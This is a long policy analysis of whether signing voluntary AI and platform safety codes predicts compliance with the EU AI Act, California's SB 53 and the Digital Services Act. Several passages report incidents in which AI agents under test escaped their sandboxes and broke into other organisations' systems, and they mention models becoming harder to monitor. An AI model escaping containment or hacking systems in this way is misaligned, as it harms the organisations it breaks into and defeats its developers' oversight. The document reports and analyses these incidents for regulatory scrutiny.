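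Since August 2026, signing may also have had a disadvantage. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the code, which sets deadlines in days. A signatory that reports a cybersecurity breach on the eighth day has missed the code's deadline, whereas a non-signatory only has to report "without undue delay" under the Act and could argue that eight days was prompt. Missing the code's deadline doesn't prove a breach of the Act, but it gives a supervisor something specific to ask about. Signatories could therefore accumulate more recorded faults than non-signatories that behave the same way.

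### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The Commission unit that was to use the new powers on the most advanced models had only 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission does have some leverage over companies that stall, because refusing a request for information can bring a fine even if the company has broken no other rule (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

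By then the office already had a serious case to consider. During the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environments and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and agents that Anthropic was testing got out and broke into the systems of three other organisations. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google disclosed a similar incident on 18 September.

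The AI Office's first formal requests for information, on 24 August, covered safety as well as copyright. Mätzler says that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people, or AI, from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some providers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them for months. Virkkunen did not say whether those providers were signatories. The signatories' taskforce would be a natural place for such a dialogue, so signing may have spared some companies a formal request.

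On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel, independent experts who advise on the Act, to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's events. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the office considered them insufficient.

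The Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. It asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Uuk included these questions in a newsletter of 24 November. The open letter on self-declared compliance, which Uuk summarised in the same issue, also urged the Commission to follow its requests by using all its powers, from evaluating models to removing them from the market.

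On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission's position had not changed two days later, when *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the Bloomberg report.

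None of these accounts mentions any action under Article 55 against Meta, xAI or a Chinese provider, though these companies may still have received questions. Virkkunen has avoided naming the recipients of the August requests. She told the scientific panel that the requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, which could include Chinese developers.

### Does the Act cover models under test?

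Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to models still being tested, so the Commission may have no case. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* sets out the legal basis for this view. The Act regulates only models that a company has placed on the EU market. Article 3(63) excludes from its definition of a general-purpose AI model those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and Article 2(8) excludes such activities from the Act's scope. On this reading, a model still in the laboratory is not legally a general-purpose AI model, so its developer would have no duty under Article 55 to assess its risks or report what it did.

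The opposite reading is based on Article 55, which expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development. Legislators would seem to have had little reason to include those risks if nothing a company did before release could count. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption.

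Supporters of the narrow reading can answer that the word "development" still has meaning under it. A company that sells a model may have to consider dangers that arose while it was building that model, such as a harmful tendency the model picked up in training, without owing any duty about models it has not yet released. Both readings fit the text, and the Commission's enforcement powers are too new for a court to have chosen between them.

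The outcome may depend on which models were involved. The exemption covers research only before a model is on the market, and Stan reported in July that one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, the exemption would be a weak defence for that model, although OpenAI could argue that the version it was testing differed from the one it sold. The location of any affected organisations also matters, because the Act defines systemic risk partly by its impact on the EU market. This helps explain why the Commission asked whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU.

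Timing might also help OpenAI. It disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, in the last weeks of the year in which the Commission had promised not to reproach signatories for incomplete implementation. But that promise was about companies that had not implemented everything immediately after signing, and applying it to a company that had signed almost a year earlier would be a generous reading.

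The code is clearer than the Act on this point. Signatories acknowledged that they should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, and promised to track serious incidents over the same period. If the narrow reading of the Act is right, OpenAI and Anthropic could have broken promises in the code without breaking the law. That would conflict with the Commission's consistent position that the code adds nothing to the Act's requirements. The incidents also wouldn't count as legal breaches, so they couldn't show whether signing the code predicts compliance with the Act.

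### What the scrutiny of two signatories implies

The press has named only full signatories as likely targets of an investigation under Article 55. It has not named Meta, which declined to sign. An observer might conclude that signing predicts regulatory trouble, or at least that it is not a sign of good conduct.

It is too early to count OpenAI and Anthropic as having broken the Act. Even a formal investigation would only mean that the Commission suspects a breach, and the Commission could still close the case without finding one or decide that the exemption applies.

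The known cases so far come largely from companies that chose to publish them, which could easily introduce detection bias. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the incidents themselves, as Google did later. A company that monitored its agents less closely, or did not disclose what it saw, would have no incident on the public record and nothing to explain to the AI Office. The AI Office has set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may eventually expose incidents that companies have not announced.

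OpenAI and Anthropic also run some of the most capable models in the world. A weaker model is less likely to escape a test environment, or to break into anything if it does, so a company that builds only weaker models can have a clean record without being more careful. A fair comparison would match signatories with non-signatories whose models have similar abilities and went through similar tests. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are the obvious candidates, but they publish too little about their internal testing for outsiders to make the comparison.

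Still, signing the code did not prevent the conduct now in question. Both companies had been signatories for about a year. They had promised to assess risks during development and to go ahead only if those risks were acceptable, but their agents broke into other organisations' systems. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that at the end of July, the same month in which it disclosed the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI published an account of how its safety and security work aligned with the code. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Soares that the incidents had shown current safeguards to be "entirely inadequate".

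These incidents are a good reason not to treat a signature as a guarantee. A bank that had relied on one as assurance that a developer could contain its own agents would have been mistaken. The incidents are weaker evidence about whether signing predicts compliance, because no comparable record exists for non-signatories. Signing may also have had an effect, since the code may have prevented other incidents, which would leave no trace, or led companies to admit sooner to those that occurred.

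That last possibility would be easiest to test on Article 55's reporting duty. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the Act. But Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. Both could be true if the notification came after the post. OpenAI's compliance with the code depends on whether it reported within five days of learning that its models were involved. If the Commission published the relevant dates for each incident, outsiders could compare signatories' reporting times with those of any non-signatories that had similar incidents.

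### What seven firms could prove

Even a complete and unbiased record would provide little evidence about whether signing predicts compliance, because Article 55 applies to so few companies. Suppose it covers seven firms, of which six signed the safety chapter and one declined. If the firm that declined were the only one to break the rules in the first year, that could still be a coincidence.

If signing has nothing to do with compliance, a single breach is equally likely to fall on any of the seven firms, so there is a one in seven chance, or about 14%, that it falls on the one that declined to sign. Newspapers would probably still report that match as proof that the refusal had been a warning. Researchers usually want a result that chance would produce less than one time in 20. With one refusal and one breach, even a perfect match could not meet that standard unless the law covered at least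 21 firms, and the code's drafters expected it to cover no more than 15.

The match would still be some evidence. If the firm that declined is three times as likely as any single signatory to be the one that breaks the rules, the chance of the match is 3 in 9, or 33%, compared with 14% if signing is irrelevant. The match is therefore about 2.3 times as likely under the first hypothesis, and a supervisor who began by giving the two equal weight should end up about 70% confident in the first. That might justify looking at the firm sooner, but it falls well short of proof.

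The same method can be applied to what has actually happened so far, with two signatories under scrutiny and the firm that declined left alone. If the Commission had picked two of the seven firms at random, the chance that both would be signatories is

(6/7) × (5/6) = 5/7 ≈ 71%.

Even if signing makes no difference, the most likely outcome is that both firms under scrutiny are signatories. If declining is a bad sign, and the firm that declined is twice as likely to be picked as each of the others, the chance that both are signatories is (6/8) × (5/7), or about 54%. The actual pattern would be unsurprising in either case, so it gives almost no reason to prefer one view to the other. The Commission did not choose at random, and the companies' own disclosures make the pattern even less informative.

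More refusals to sign would make it easier to tell whether signing predicts compliance. If two of the seven firms had declined and only those two broke the rules, the match would occur by chance one time in 21. More years of records would help less than one might expect, because a firm with poor controls this year will probably have poor controls next year, so seven firms observed for three years are not 21 independent cases.

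## White House and Seoul commitments, and the state laws that followed

The leading AI developers in the United States made joint commitments to the White House in July 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 they promised to publish safety frameworks. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest of them to publish such a framework and follow it.

### What the White House signatories could show

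Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The signatories made eight promises, including testing models for dangerous abilities, watermarking AI-generated audio and images, and protecting unreleased model weights, the files of numbers that anyone could use to run the model. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force.

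In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had made public by the end of 2024. The promises were too loose to score directly, so the researchers turned phrases from them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company earned a point only if its own publications showed that it met the indicator, so leaks and press reports did not count.

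The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of them scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia, IBM and Cohere. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged a little over 50%.

The 53% is not the share of promises that companies kept, because only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. A company has good reason not to describe how it monitors its own staff for theft, and some signatories largely do not develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The July 2023 text also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version covered only models more powerful than the company's own best, so a company could release several products without the promises applying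 to any.

The study can't show how signing affected companies' behavior, because it has no non-signatories and no scores from before the companies signed. The researchers' automated searches covered each company's actions since the beginning of 2023, so a policy from that spring could earn a point for a promise made in July. Early signatories scored higher than late ones, but six of the first seven were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models, and those six had the highest scores. This makes the effect of signing early hard to separate from that of Forum membership. The first seven also had 17 months between signing and the cut-off date, while Apple had five.

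Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report publicly six months after making such commitments, partly to clarify whether they had done anything they would not have done otherwise. The White House had not set up any way to monitor the commitments.

### Seoul's promise to publish

The Seoul commitments included a much easier promise to check, which was to publish a framework for managing severe risks. Sixteen companies agreed to this in May 2024 and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The signatories also promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

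By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) points out that the other eight signatories had not honoured their commitment. Those eight included all three Chinese signatories: MiniMax, 01.ai and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). A promise to publish a document leaves little room for interpretation, yet only 60% of the signatories had kept it after a year and a half.

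MiniMax had not kept its voluntary promise, but in August 2026 it was the only Chinese company for which researchers could find the training-data summary that EU law now requires. One company proves little, but this is the opposite of what one would expect if companies that break voluntary promises were also more likely to neglect legal obligations.

The safety frameworks that companies published also scored poorly in one assessment of their quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was on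 matters that at least one competitor had already addressed.

The frameworks were weakest in the parts an outsider would need to hold a company to its commitments. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. The grades cover only what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than its framework commits it to. Stelling and colleagues also concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Even so, a vague framework is easy to comply with, and this became a legal issue once California made the frameworks binding.

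### How California turned the promises into law

California's legislators built their law on these voluntary frameworks. They wrote in the statute that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) reproduces this finding in a dataset of safety rules. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of the most advanced AI.

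The law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count as a company violating its own framework.

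The industry was divided over the bill. Anthropic backed it early, and OpenAI and Meta gave it "soft support" while warning about a patchwork of state laws, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. Industry lobby groups opposed it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most ambitious had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

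This history makes it harder to test whether promises predict compliance. When legislators base a law on what leading companies already do, those companies will tend to comply even if signing the commitments had no effect on them and was unrelated to their character. A law that required companies to do something new would be a better test.

### Which frameworks were ready

In December 2025, a month before the duty began, METR listed published frameworks from eight large American companies that had signed the Seoul commitments: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Anthropic and xAI also issued new documents that month. So the leading developers had frameworks in place on time, although these did not necessarily contain everything the statute requires.

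All eight companies had signed the Seoul commitments, so signing them cannot help predict which companies will break SB 53. The 2023 White House commitments are little more help, because all of the eight except xAI signed those too.

Companies seem to have written more because binding laws were about to take effect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But it judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions. The five include full signatories of the EU code, one partial signatory and the company that declined to sign it.

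### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks of the law taking effect, against OpenAI, the company with the highest score on the White House commitments. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

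OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), which this model had not shown. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report published with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

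Critics rejected both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that an older and weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI could not prove that the new model lacked this ability. The group added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. OpenAI did disclose its interpretation, which counts against any suggestion that it hid a departure from the framework. But a duty to follow the framework doesn't constrain a company much if the company can decide what a rule means once the rule becomes inconvenient.

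California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has not publicly resolved the dispute, and no enforcement action under SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public. His office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A week later he said he was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The xAI investigation in that report concerned sexually explicit images made without people's consent, not safety frameworks. On 30 September, Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta* that the attorney general's team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic.

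The allegation is weak evidence that OpenAI complies less than its rivals, because the Midas Project could make it only by comparing a fairly specific framework with a detailed safety report. A company whose framework said that it "may consider" extra safeguards would have given the group nothing to compare. Under SB 53, violations are therefore easier to detect at companies that promise more, and the best-known developers also attract extra attention. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, made the related complaint that the law demands little, since a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed.

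### Changing the promise

A company can lawfully revise a framework it finds inconvenient, provided that it publishes the new version and justifies the change. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), by a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, traced 710 commitments through successive versions of these frameworks. For 64% of the material changes, someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would not learn both that the commitment had changed and in which direction. In about half of those cases, the account mentioned the general type of commitment but not what had happened to it.

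Zhu traced revisions that five large developers made in 2026. The developers differ in whether they signed the EU code. The last column below excludes new commitments and counts a commitment as weakened if the company removed it or moved it to another document.

| Developer | EU code | Material changes | Not clearly identified in the company's account | Weakened, as a share of altered commitments |
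|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | 86 | 67% | 93% |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | 27 | 48% | 38% |
| Microsoft | Signed | 21 | 86% | 69% |
| Meta | Declined | 81 | 67% | 46% |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | 44 | No account published | 71% |

Meta described its changes about as clearly as the three full signatories, which together left 66% of theirs unclear. It also weakened a smaller share of its existing commitments than Anthropic or Microsoft did, and it added 57 new ones. Meta is the only company in the comparison that declined the code, so these results are not enough to conclude that declining is a good sign. But the table does not support the idea that signatories maintain their published commitments more carefully.

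xAI stands out for another reason. It published no account of any kind for this revision or for three earlier ones that Zhu traced. SB 53 has required a justification for material changes since January, and the EU code's safety chapter, which xAI signed, calls for a changelog. Zhu makes no finding that xAI broke either. The statute does not define "material modification", Zhu's own test applies to single commitments and not to a framework as a whole, and xAI could have sent a changelog to the EU's AI Office without publishing it. Still, anyone looking for a possible breach that is visible from outside would do well to start here, and the company concerned had signed the relevant part of the EU code.

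Zhu was the only human coder and relied on versions of Anthropic's Claude for much of the coding and for every reliability check. The models' codes often differed from the study's on whether a change was clearly or partly announced, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

Anthropic's revision of its voluntary policy shows how far a company's voluntary commitments can diverge from its binding ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. It also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, first issued in December 2025, whose wording closely follows SB 53. Anthropic moved some of its promises about security audits into that document but did not mention this when it explained the revision. The original voluntary policy was therefore a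 poor guide to the company's legal obligations.

A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. If SB 53 led companies to do so, weakening should have become more common after January 2026. In the revisions for which companies published an account, the weakened share was 78% before that date and 72% after. This comparison cannot rule out the effect, because the two groups contain only three and five revisions and involve different companies. But companies were already loosening their frameworks before California made them binding.

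### Incidents the law did not reach

California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the best-known AI safety failure of the law's first year, in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The law requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Companies report covered incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

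OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway and in August asked California to strengthen the law. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had opposed SB 53, but the United States Studies Centre recorded "soft support". Whatever its earlier position, OpenAI's request shows that a company's attitude to a rule can be a poor predictor of its attitude a year later.

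Meta made a similar disclosure. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists it with OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that have reported models getting beyond their test environments. Signatories of the EU code were therefore not the only companies willing to admit such incidents.

More evidence will come from New York and Illinois, which have passed comparable laws that take effect at the start of 2027 (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). New York's law is nearly identical to California's but sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), California is still settling basic questions, such as how detailed a framework must be and how to sort incident reports. Until it does, few breaches will be clear enough to count.

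### Who signs what

The eight large American developers have signed codes less consistently than they would if a signature reflected a lasting trait such as conscientiousness. In that case, the same companies would sign every code and the same ones would refuse.

| Developer | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | Federal testing, by June 2026 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
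| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Agreed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed | Agreed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed | Agreed | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Signed | Agreed | Did not sign |
| Amazon | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not reported | Did not sign |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | Declined | Had not agreed | Signed |
| xAI | Did not sign | Signed | Safety chapter only | Agreed | Signed |
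| Nvidia | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Not reported | Signed |

Meta's choices vary the most. After it declined the EU code, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before passing them to trusted partners. Later that month Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to these voluntary reviews, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, citing the *New York Times*. Meta had not publicly confirmed what it had discussed with the administration.

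Three months later Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. He had reportedly drafted it himself. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation at a state dinner the week before. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the signing lunch, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support.

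The accord calls for companies to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of it. Its auditing provision goes further than what many of the frameworks SaferAI graded had promised. But the accord has no penalties or timeline, and Trump called it morally binding while saying that AI companies should police themselves.

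Meta may be willing to make promises about safety as long as no government can inspect how it keeps them, which would explain most of its decisions. The EU code would have given the AI Office regular access to its safety documents, and federal testing would have given officials access to the models themselves. Under the accord, the auditors report to the company's own board. The White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments also left checking largely to the companies. Meta may also have accepted the accord because it helped write it. Both explanations concern the terms of the particular code, so neither is much help in predicting whether Meta will obey a binding law.

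Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch, but neither company signed. This seems a poor sign of how they will treat binding rules, because both had already signed the far more demanding EU code and Microsoft had agreed to federal testing in May. OpenAI, by contrast, accepted everything in the table but faces the first public allegation under SB 53 and questions from the European Commission.

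## The EU disinformation code and the Digital Services Act

The EU's regulation of social networks is older than any AI law and has produced decisions to examine. The largest platforms signed an EU code on disinformation years before the Digital Services Act bound them. Twitter, now X, left the code in May 2023, three months before the company's main duties under the Act began. In December 2025, X became the first company the European Commission fined under the Act.

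### Three versions of one code

Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the Code of Practice on Disinformation in October 2018. Microsoft joined in 2019 and TikTok in 2020. According to the European Commission, these were the first self-regulatory standards the industry had agreed on to fight disinformation. The subjects covered included political advertising, fake accounts and support for researchers, and companies reported on their own performance. When the Commission reviewed the code in 2020, it found that signatories applied it inconsistently and that the code lacked common indicators for measuring results.

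A stronger version followed in June 2022, adding performance indicators, regular reports and a permanent taskforce. Its drafters already intended it to become a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, according to the signatories' Transparency Centre. The current text has 43 commitments and 128 measures. Signatories choose which to accept, so two signatories may have promised quite different things.

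The third version of the code has almost the same text but a new legal status. On 13 February 2025 the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, endorsed it as a code of conduct under the Act, effective 1 July. Irish Legal News' *Disinformation code of practice to be integrated into EU Digital Services Act* reported that it had 42 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part* called X the "notable exception" among the major platforms.

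Under the code's new status, the European Commission said, full adherence may count as an appropriate way for a very large platform to reduce its risks. Independent auditors also check each year whether the platform keeps its commitments. According to the Act's preamble, taking part in a code does not by itself create a presumption of compliance, but regulators could hold it against a platform if it refuses the Commission's invitation without a proper explanation. That consequence goes further than the extra paperwork facing AI developers that have not signed the EU code for general-purpose AI.

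### The Act's risk duties

The strictest rules in the Digital Services Act apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks from the design and use of their services. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to minors. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice* also lists negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes". Article 35 requires the companies to reduce these risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The first group of platforms, including X, had to comply from the end of August 2023.

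These duties are about as open-ended as Article 55 of the AI Act. Most disinformation is lawful, and the Digital Services Act does not require platforms to remove it, so the Commission has to show that a platform assessed the risk badly or did too little about it. This has been slow. In December 2023 the Commission opened a case against X that included its measures against information manipulation. A year later it opened a case against TikTok over election risks, after Romania annulled the first round of its presidential election. The Commission's enforcement record, updated on 6 November 2026, shows no finding on either subject.

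Signing a disinformation code therefore can't yet be compared with compliance with binding obligations on disinformation. But two narrower commitments in the 2022 code closely match obligations in the Act, and the Commission has ruled or given a preliminary view on both.

| | Promise in the 2022 code | Duty in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising archive | Keep a complete, current and usable archive of political and issue advertising, with tools for searching it | Article 39: keep a searchable, reliable public archive of all advertising until a year after each advertisement last ran |
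| Researchers' access to data | Give automated, near-real-time access to public data for research on disinformation, wherever safe and practicable | Article 40(12): give qualifying researchers access to public data without undue delay, for research on systemic risks |

The code's commitments match the Act's obligations less closely on advertising than on data. The code's commitment to archive political advertisements required little of TikTok, which bans them, while the Act's archive requirement covers every advertisement TikTok shows.

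### X leaves and is fined

Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible for the Act, announced Twitter's departure from the code in May 2023. He told the company, "You can run but you can't hide," and warned that its legal obligations remained.

On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act, which Pingen (2026) sets out in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. X's paid blue checkmark deceived users and exposed them to impersonation scams, contrary to the ban on deceptive design in Article 25(1). Its advertising archive was too opaque and unreliable for outsiders to use properly, which breached Article 39. X also breached Article 40(12) by restricting researchers' access to public data. They could no longer collect it independently, and the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission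 fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* describes the official route to it as full of obstacles.

Two of the three breaches concerned matters on which the 2022 code also contains commitments. The third, which concerned the checkmark, has no direct counterpart in the code.

X and Musk have each asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision (cases T-114/26 and T-121/26). The United States applied to intervene on their side on 24 September 2026 (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). The Commission told reporters the next day that it was ready to defend the fine (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). Until the court rules, the breaches are a regulator's findings, which X disputes.

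X has meanwhile agreed to make its advertising archive faster and more searchable, give eligible researchers free access to public data, and drop the contract terms that forbade those researchers to scrape the site, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). These changes are close to the measures in the 2022 code. The Board for Digital Services judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures, but the Commission accepted it in July after clarifying several points. X has until about mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit.

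In January 2026, the Commission opened a separate investigation into X's recommender systems and Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. Users had been asking Grok on X to undress people in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse and argues that the Act's risk duties should have helped to prevent them. If the Commission finds that X breached those duties, the finding will be its first against X that concerns systemic risk itself.

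### Meta and TikTok stay

Meta remained in the code, but its clearest conflict with the Act concerns data it had promised to researchers. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against Meta, partly because it was winding down CrowdTangle just before the European elections. Journalists and academics used the tool to follow public posts in near real time. Meta closed it in August and offered a replacement with stricter conditions of access.

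In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had both failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. It also preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard for users to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). A preliminary finding is a reasoned accusation. The company can read the file and reply, and the Commission may drop the point.

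Meta settled part of the case a year later. Under commitments that the Commission made binding on 30 November 2026, users will reach the reporting tools in two clicks instead of the current 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). Meta has four months to make the change. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* does not mention researchers' data, and the Commission has announced no final decision on that point.

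In July 2026 the Commission also objected to addictive features such as infinite scrolling on Facebook and Instagram. On 3 December it issued preliminary findings on scam advertisements, which it said had produced billions of impressions in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had not learned from experience, and the risk had remained largely unchanged while the company completed its first four annual risk assessments.

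TikTok's record is similar. In May 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's advertising archive did not properly show what the advertisements contained, whom they targeted or who had paid for them. TikTok offered to fix the archive, and the Commission made TikTok's commitments binding on 5 December 2025, the day it fined X for breaching the same article. The finding about researchers' access to data is still open.

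Three more preliminary findings against TikTok came in 2026, one in February on addictive design, one in July on the protection of minors, and one in November on a feed that can lead users into long runs of videos about sadness or body image. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the November finding rests on Articles 34 and 35 and has implications for other platforms with similar feeds. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the February finding "categorically false and entirely meritless".

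### Google and Microsoft, and promises dropped one at a time

Google and Microsoft have stayed in the code and have faced no formal proceedings. The European Commission has sent five requests for information about YouTube, four each about Google Search and Bing, and two about LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. A company can avoid proceedings by conceding quickly as well as by behaving well. In June 2024, after one of those requests, LinkedIn withdrew a tool that let advertisers target people by the groups they had joined.

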